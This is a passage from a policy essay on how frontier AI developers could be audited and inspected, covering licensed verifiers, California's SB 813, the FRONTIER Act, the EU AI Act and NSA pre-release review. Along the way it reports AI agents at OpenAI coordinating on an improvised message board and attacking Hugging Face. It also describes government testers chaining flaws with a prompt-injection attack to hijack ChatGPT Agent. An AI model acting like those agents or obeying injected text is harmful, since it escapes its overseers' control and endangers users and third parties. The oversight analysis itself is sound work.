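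A contract that the developer can't cancel would fix rotation's weakness in the early years. If Anthropic had to pay Accenture for five years regardless of its findings, and could not renew the deal afterwards, Accenture's evaluation fees would no longer depend on its conclusions. Accenture could still lose its other business with Anthropic, so these terms would do more to protect the independence of a nonprofit with no such business. Developers could offer terms like these without waiting for a regulator.

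Cooling-off periods are the only one of these remedies that deals with people's careers. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company must wait a year before giving a senior finance job to someone who has just audited it. Brundage and colleagues would apply such a rule in both directions, so the employee who left Anthropic for METR could not immediately assess Anthropic. If the rule covered only the former employer, that person could examine OpenAI in the meantime, which would waste much less expertise than a ban on all auditing. Former employees should also not assess the company until they have sold any shares in it.

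Any of these rules would be weaker if developers could avoid them by declining audits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would cover auditing and embedded evaluators. Compulsory audits would give evaluators a better bargaining position than SecureBio had with its four days. But if the law still let developers choose their own auditors, it would also create a large market for the most agreeable ones, as Gujarat's did.

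## Licensing private verifiers

The state can license auditors to try to keep the most agreeable ones out of the market. The fullest version of this idea is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They propose that the government choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to develop better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcome.

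Anthropic, Clark's company, would be a customer in this market, though he and Hadfield published an earlier version of the proposal in 2019, before the company existed. Their private regulators would have more power than the independent verification organisations (IVOs) in current American laws and bills. A private regulator could write detailed rules for its clients, whereas an IVO assesses a developer and recommends changes.

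### What the argument assumes

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to be better than a government agency at hiring experts. Private bodies can pay more than the civil service and fill jobs faster, but AI developers can usually outbid both. The state's licensing office would also need some of the same experts, though fewer, to judge whether a verifier's methods work.

Competition between verifiers is supposed to improve their methods. One might search transcripts for deception while another studied the activity inside models, and the rest could copy whichever method found more real dangers. A single government inspectorate would have less reason to experiment. But the developer picks the verifier, and a developer in a hurry may prefer one that finds less. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an artificial hip with dangerous design flaws. They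 approached several of the private bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, and at least one was prepared to approve the hip.

In a regulatory market, the government should take away a lenient verifier's licence, so it has to know which verifiers are lenient. For self-driving cars, it could count crashes. Catastrophes from frontier models are, one hopes, much too rare to count in this way. Suppose a verifier claims to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each of its clients below 1 percent. To show this with 95 percent confidence from its record alone, it would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05, and with three clients that would take a century.

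Officials would have to judge verifiers by their methods and by smaller incidents instead. They could repeat a sample of each verifier's work, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the pollution audits. This would take expertise, but much less labour than verifying everything. Licensing is still defensible, but the case for it is weaker because the state can't simply set an outcome and wait to see who achieves it.

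### California and Illinois

California passed a law on licensed verifiers in September 2026, but it leaves out the compulsory part. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs), what criteria they must meet, and how they can lose the title. The title means that an auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, not that the state endorses any model the auditor has assessed.

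A developer can pay an IVO reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO relies on the developer operationally and whether the developer could control its conclusions. Conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity are among the possible grounds for ending a designation. These rules are sensible, but a developer could still replace an IVO that criticizes it the following year, so the auditor in the $10 million example would have the same reason to keep quiet.

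Developers don't have to use an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary, and the law states that a developer can operate in California without an audit. The legal benefit of volunteering is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case.

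Two months earlier, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Ordinary auditors would have checked whether AI systems met the legal minimum, and IVOs whether systems substantially exceeded it and kept risk at an appropriate level. An earlier version had also offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The final law only requires the agency to identify existing standards and consult working groups about them, so California will recognise expert auditors without specifying how safe a model has to be.

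The July version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if the legislature also enacted AB 1405, a companion bill about auditors in general. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and giving the public a way to report their misconduct. The final text of SB 813 drops the link to AB 1405, so California can designate IVOs even without a register of ordinary auditors.

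Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits every year from 2028, the year California's criteria are due. The two laws could work well together, because a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois could hire one that California has designated. But the Illinois law is built around the developers' own safety frameworks, so the audits will presumably reveal more about whether developers follow their frameworks than about whether those frameworks are adequate. A year is also a long time between audits. OpenAI's agents started using their improvised message board on 12 May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, so the whole episode could have fallen between two annual audits.

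### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their June draft, under which licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether companies followed their safety plans. Under the July bill, ordinary auditors would check whether large developers follow their plans, and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would judge whether very large developers' plans are adequate.

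| Developer | Threshold | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | None, but the developer must publish information about its models and report incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by an IVO as well |

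These thresholds cover many well-funded start-ups with few customers, which California's revenue test of $500 million a year misses. But they cover a developer only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would avoid both kinds of outside check. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This restriction could leave a serious gap if better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with less computing power.

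The compliance auditor needs no licence but must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report.

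The bill is unclear about what officials would receive. Two clauses give them a redacted copy of the compliance audit, while a third requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) campaigns for compulsory audits. In a statement on Capitol Releases, it called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

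### How an IVO would judge a developer

An IVO would report at least every six months on the dangers of a very large developer's models, including models that only its staff use. It would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on the response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion.

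If new evidence overturned an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report, which may be too slow. If an IVO had decided on 4 July, when OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server, that its last assessment was no longer valid, its report would have been due on 11 July, the day the agents attacked Hugging Face. A good IVO would presumably alert someone sooner. The bill sets a shorter limit of 72 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, but the attack fell far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

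The bill also defines "adequate" oddly. Precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. In the launch example, a month's delay costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The expected harm from launching immediately is $20 billion. If the model's anticipated benefits are $50 billion, it passes the test without the delay, even though waiting would avoid $5 billion of expected harm for $2 billion. Cost-benefit analysis usually weighs each extra precaution against its cost, but under the bill's definition the model only has to be better than no model at all. The most useful models would therefore need the fewest precautions.

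The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by writing strict minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. Without them, the IVO would have to decide how many medical advances justify a given risk of a cyberattack on a power grid. Two competent IVOs could apply the bill's single public standard to the same model and reach opposite conclusions because they valued the benefits differently. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification and sponsored SB 813, praises the bill for setting this standard.

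### Losing a licence

An applicant for a licence would submit its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. Accenture would presumably struggle to meet the independence requirement because it has so much other business with Anthropic. Panels of outside experts could advise on licensing decisions, which would help an office with few specialists.

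The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, used obsolete methods or departed seriously from its plan. An IVO would also lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to look hard for weaknesses, but also a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, which could make the important ones easy to overlook.

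The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from almost every claim arising from a catastrophe, although Fathom describes the verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes. People who were seriously injured, or the families of people who died, could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Losing the licence would therefore be the main penalty for careless work, which could go unnoticed for a long time, judging by the calculation of 300 developer-years.

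The developer would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation for each day it denied an IVO access or failed to respond to a report. A violation that continued for a year could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. In its response, the developer would have to describe what it had done or intended to do, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Federal regulations could make some of them compulsory.

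Without such regulations, the IVO's main remedy for a dangerous model would be to ask the Secretary of Commerce for an emergency order, which requires a present or impending catastrophic risk. Fathom wants the government to be able to intervene earlier. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, similarly argues that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools to support them. Amodei went further in a June 2026 essay. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he proposed compulsory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with the power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let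 a developer release a model without waiting for an IVO's conclusion.

### State laws and the bill's prospects

The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this ban. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and bring cases under the federal law. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready. Its concern is reasonable, because very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to handle them.

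Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that replaces the ban with what she calls "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws that protect people better than the federal one would survive. Reporting deadlines are easy to compare. The July bill gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, so if that deadline stayed in the bill, California's 15-day limit would be preempted, but a state could still require a report within 48 hours. Whole systems of auditing would be harder to compare, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective".

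Technology companies object that a federal floor would leave them with different rules in different states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued for one standard that companies could follow everywhere. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections. CCIA's economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue. But the estimate covers every kind of state AI law and rests on CCIA's own assumptions about faster adoption, so it is of little use in judging a bill that concerns a few frontier developers.

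The bill began with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 1 December, Trahan was still reworking the text, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement.

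Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) suggests that some Republicans might also support AI rules, but President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry, and he could veto the bill.

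### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Another proposal would give the work to one industry standards body instead of several competing verifiers. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. Almost every brokerage that deals with the public has to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for most of this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the rules and hears appeals.

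An AI version of FINRA could write technical standards faster than Congress and pay its experts well. Developers also couldn't choose a lenient verifier, since there would be only one. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one with little effect on its budget or on people who want to buy shares. If an AI body had six large developers as members, expelling one might cut its income by a sixth and would shut down one of the world's biggest AI companies, so it would presumably be very reluctant to do so.

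Self-regulation failed to uncover the largest fraud in the securities industry's history, even with thousands of members. Bernard Madoff had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and examiners visited his brokerage for years without discovering his Ponzi scheme. The SEC also missed it, despite detailed tips, so the case is better evidence of weak examination than of a problem specific to private regulators.

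American courts also limit the power of private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily prevented FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC reviewed the decision. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because an IVO would only refer a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce, who would decide whether to stop it.

### Established companies and everyday harms

Critics often say that licensing protects established companies from newcomers. Broadband Breakfast reports that Bogen and her colleagues at CDT warned in September 2026 about capture and "regulatory moats", and that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's support is a reason to read the bill carefully, but a developer might sincerely want a law that binds its rivals too.

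The cost of verification is a weak argument against this bill. If an IVO charged $5 million a year, about five times what Brundage and colleagues guessed for a moderately thorough audit, its fees over three years would total $15 million. That is 0.15 percent of the $10 billion that even the smallest very large developer would have spent on AI. A newcomer below the threshold wouldn't need an IVO.

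Established companies could gain more by influencing what counts as good evidence. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. If those engineers treated OpenAI's monitoring as normal, a small developer might have to use a fifth as much computing power for monitoring as for the activity it covers. A developer that publishes its model's weights couldn't monitor other people's copies at all. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs use different methods, so a newcomer could look for one that accepted another way of showing safety. A careless developer could also look for one with low standards.

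CDT also noted that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, like SB 53's, requires more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so a hiring system that rejected thousands of qualified Black applicants would not meet it.

Outsiders can sometimes detect everyday harms without a licence, because these harms happen often enough for people to find a pattern. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that software used to predict reoffending rated Black defendants as more dangerous than comparable white ones. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, and the company later confirmed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites both cases in its analysis of SB 813. The FRONTIER Act would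 leave general civil rights and consumer protection laws in force.

This is only a partial answer, because ProPublica could compare the software's predictions with criminal records, while rejected job applicants rarely see anyone else's results. California's law is broader here, since an IVO can specialise in any risk from an AI system, including discrimination. Expertise in cyberattacks wouldn't help much with auditing for discrimination, so a separate designation for civil rights auditors seems more sensible than asking every IVO to cover every risk.

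### The PIP breast implants

European governments have relied on approved private verifiers, called "notified bodies", for medical devices since the 1990s. A manufacturer of a risky device chooses and pays a notified body, and needs its certificate before selling the device in the European Union. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

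For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in the approved design. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so the staff had time to hide the evidence. It never inspected the company's business records or had an implant tested. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after doctors had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, at least 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

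TÜV Rheinland may have done roughly what European law expected of it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect records or test devices, and had to take such steps only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. A dishonest company will hide such evidence, so a verifier that waits for it is easy to fool.

| Regime | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can act on them |
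|---|---|---|---|---|
| European medical devices in PIP's time | Manufacturer, from approved bodies | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and notified body | The notified body can refuse or withdraw a certificate; governments can ban the device |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an IVO | Developer | Developer, which need not publish them | Nobody gains a new power to act, though a court can consider the audit |
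| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Developer; the public sees a redacted version | Federal and state attorneys general can sue if the developer broke its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer and Under Secretary; the public sees a redacted version | The Secretary of Commerce can stop a model in an emergency |
| Industry body like FINRA | Nobody, because membership is compulsory | Members | Industry body and the agency above it | The body can punish members, subject to government review |

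PIP could not legally sell its implants without a certificate, so TÜV Rheinland had more power than an American IVO would have, but it lacked information. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could demand any record it reasonably needed, and a developer that refused would face daily fines. That power would have helped with PIP, because the silicone invoices didn't match the approved design. An AI verifier could similarly compare a developer's computing bills with its disclosed training runs. But the verifier would still have to think to ask for the right records, and neither SB 813 nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act requires surprise checks.

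### Too few verifiers

After the PIP scandal, the European Union required surprise inspections of manufacturers at least once every five years and made it much harder to become a notified body. About 80 notified bodies worked under the old rules in 2012. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had approval. Many manufacturers couldn't get new certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 so that hospitals wouldn't run short of devices.

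AI has far fewer developers to check. If six companies met the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold, their IVOs would have to write at least 12 regular reports a year. Under the bill, an IVO could subcontract specialised work, such as tests for biological weapons, but would remain responsible for the result. Two or three good organisations could probably do this work, although each would need many more staff than most AI evaluators have now.

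Two or three verifiers may be too few for licensing to work as intended, because the state has to be able to revoke a licence. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when KPMG, one of the four large audit firms left after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, admitted helping rich clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. KPMG paid $456 million, and the government agreed not to pursue a criminal conviction if the firm complied with the terms of their agreement. Many observers thought prosecutors feared reducing the four firms to three.

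The Under Secretary would find it even harder to revoke a licence if only two IVOs had one, because the remaining IVO would then have every large developer as a client and no competitor. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number of IVOs and their independence. That would help Congress notice the problem early, but to remove a bad verifier, the Under Secretary would also need a replacement ready to take over its work immediately.

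## Inspection by the state itself

A government with its own inspectors could revoke a bad verifier's licence without waiting for a private replacement. It could also do several things that it can't fully delegate to a private body through a licence.

A public authority can compel a company to hand over evidence it would rather withhold, as California has done by subpoenaing OpenAI. Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would depend on the government for this power.

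Some tests require classified information, including tests of whether a chatbot's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, on a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Private testers can hire people with security clearances, but the government decides who gets a clearance.

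A government can also order a company to stop, whereas American courts are wary of letting a private body such as FINRA shut down a business on its own authority.

Finally, a government is accountable to voters for the risks it accepts on a hospital's behalf, while METR is unelected. This advantage is smaller when the inspection is secret, because voters can judge only what they find out.

### The European Commission's powers

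The European Union's AI Act gives most of these powers to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers must document every such model. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

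| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and explanations from the developer | Two sets of requests in late August |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to source code if necessary | None announced |
| Corrective measures | Require the developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
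| Fine | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

Each request must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can order a developer to reduce such a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. This requirement protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it would slow the Commission in an emergency like the one in July.

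The first requests went out on 29 August according to Mondaq, but on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In one set, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. It has not named the recipients, though its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so a good part of this first effort concerned copyright rather than safety.

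The Commission has talked about its stronger powers more than it has used them. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), it had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself. This suggests that it could not yet fully do so when Regnier spoke.

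A fine of 3 percent of turnover would exceed the $2 billion cost of waiting in the launch example only if the company's turnover was above about $67 billion. Losing access to a market of 450 million people would hurt the company much more. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks having to stop using a system until a company can prove compliance may be the bigger risk.

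The Commission could withdraw a model from European customers, but it could not order OpenAI to stop training the next one in America. It is unclear how far the Act covers models used only by a company's own staff, such as most of the agents in the July attack. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Engineers and contractors inside the companies can help the Commission find problems by sending the AI Office anonymous reports, and they can answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. Businesses that build products on another company's model can lodge formal complaints about the model's developer. The complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a hospital that suffered a cyberattack would have to raise the matter another way.

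### What the Code of Practice leaves to outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models but does not say that outsiders must do it. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, largely fills this gap. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show this another way.

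Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to test a model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. A developer can skip the outside test for a particular risk if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

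The developer chooses the evaluators, as factories in Gujarat used to choose their auditors. Because so few teams are qualified, a developer might search in good faith and still not find one, so the second exception could matter a lot.

Still, the Commission's first requests asked about these outside evaluations, and it could fine a company for a misleading answer. Private evaluators run most of the tests, and officials with legal powers check who did the work and how, which is a sensible use of a small public staff. If an evaluation looks inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own.

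### The American voluntary route

The American federal government has so far only asked developers for access to their models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not allow the section on these arrangements to be used to create a compulsory licence.

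The period in an earlier draft was 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because developers can do the review alongside other pre-release work and lose no time, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He added that the review should cover only models that represent a real jump in cyber capability, not every new version. He is right that a parallel review causes little delay, but a series of small updates can add up to such a jump, so someone would have to track their combined effect.

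The agencies met their deadline of 1 August for the detailed framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to give reassuring answers, but that case doesn't extend to the terms of access. Without those terms, voters can't tell what the government is allowed to inspect or whether it has done so.

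### The American AI Security Act

The White House's executive order on AI "lacks real teeth", according to *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), from the office of Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey. On 10 November, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act.

Under the bill, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or deploying substantial modifications. They would also hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and that developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations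 before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

If six developers each submitted four models or substantial modifications a year, and every review took the full 60 days, the NSA would have about four reviews under way at any time. If each developer submitted one a month, it would have about twelve. The NSA's workload would therefore depend heavily on how the Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, defined a substantial modification.

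American drug law once had a similar deadline. From 1938, a company could sell a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, doubted the safety evidence for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She couldn't prove it was dangerous, so she kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress changed the law the next year so that companies needed the FDA's explicit approval.

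New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a single extension, so an NSA reviewer who still had doubts on day 60 could not extend the review again, as Kelsey did. Requiring the NSA to approve each model before release would fix this, but an overworked agency could then keep a useful model off the market for months by doing nothing. Letting the NSA extend a review again if it gave specific reasons that a court could examine would probably be better.

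A review before release also comes too late for dangers that arise during testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, also leaves out these dangers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It would therefore probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, although the sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

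### What the government institutes can see

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have more experience testing frontier models than any other public bodies. Both work by agreement with the developers and have no legal right to enter a laboratory. According to index.vn, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have voluntary agreements with CAISI.

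OpenAI's September 2025 account of its work with the two institutes shows what a willing developer will share. The British testers saw prototypes of safeguards against biological misuse, versions of models without some protections, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI through text it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day.

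This result is strong evidence against the view that governments are too slow or ignorant to test AI. Finding the flaws took people who understood both ordinary software security and the odd weaknesses of language models. But OpenAI also had a strong commercial interest in having the flaws found before criminals found them. The institutes have much less leverage when a finding would delay a developer by six months. They also mostly examine models and safeguards, so they would learn little about how managers respond to an alarming incident unless the company chose to tell them.

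CAISI's position is weak too. As of June 2026, Congress had never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Commerce Secretary renamed it and changed its focus in 2025, and a future secretary could presumably do so again.

### Whether governments have the staff

The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Half would pay 200 people $250,000 each, and the other half would cover the computing bill for 125 investigations as expensive as the one by Wijk and colleagues. So Congress could afford a serious inspectorate for a handful of companies. Pay is the bigger difficulty, because the ordinary federal scale stops at about $200,000, and frontier developers pay their best researchers many times that.

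Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, while supporters of private verification say that governments can't hire experts. Both are describing the same shortage of qualified people, which moving the work from one kind of organisation to another does not fix.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) suggests that research centres sponsored by American government agencies, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, should assess models, and that the agencies should make the final decisions. The centres have secure buildings and experience of both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

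The proposal also addresses a flaw in Trump's order, which lets the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models cross it. An outside assessor with clearance could catch mistakes in a secret process that nobody else can check. The outside assessment would slow the process a little, and the centres would still depend on the defence agencies that sponsor them.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. This would remove the danger of development continuing while the government has no inspectors, but it would give anyone who opposes AI development altogether a reason to keep the agency unstaffed.

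### Capture and political pressure

Public inspectors do not depend on developers for their next contract, but ministers, lobbyists and future employers can all put pressure on them. This pressure can lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

A recent case involving Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, shows how hard it is to establish regulatory capture. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer in Singapore, for suspected chip smuggling. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and after that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until November 2026, during a public scandal over Nvidia's links to the company. The department says it followed proper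 procedure, and handing a criminal case to prosecutors can be normal. The case still matters for AI oversight because CAISI belongs to the same department, and the FRONTIER Act would put its new AI regulator there.

Politicians can also use inspection to harm companies they oppose. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that Trump's order could help the government act against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* connects this warning to Anthropic, which the Defense Department labelled a supply chain risk earlier in 2026. The label bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn it.

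Making review compulsory would increase the harm an official could do by abusing it. An official who disliked a company could recommend expensive changes to its model and cite classified reasons that the company could not rebut in public. Published standards, written reasons and a judge with clearance to read the classified parts would reduce this danger. They would also help prevent favoritism, because an official who approved a friend's model without proper scrutiny would have to leave a record.

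### The state as a customer

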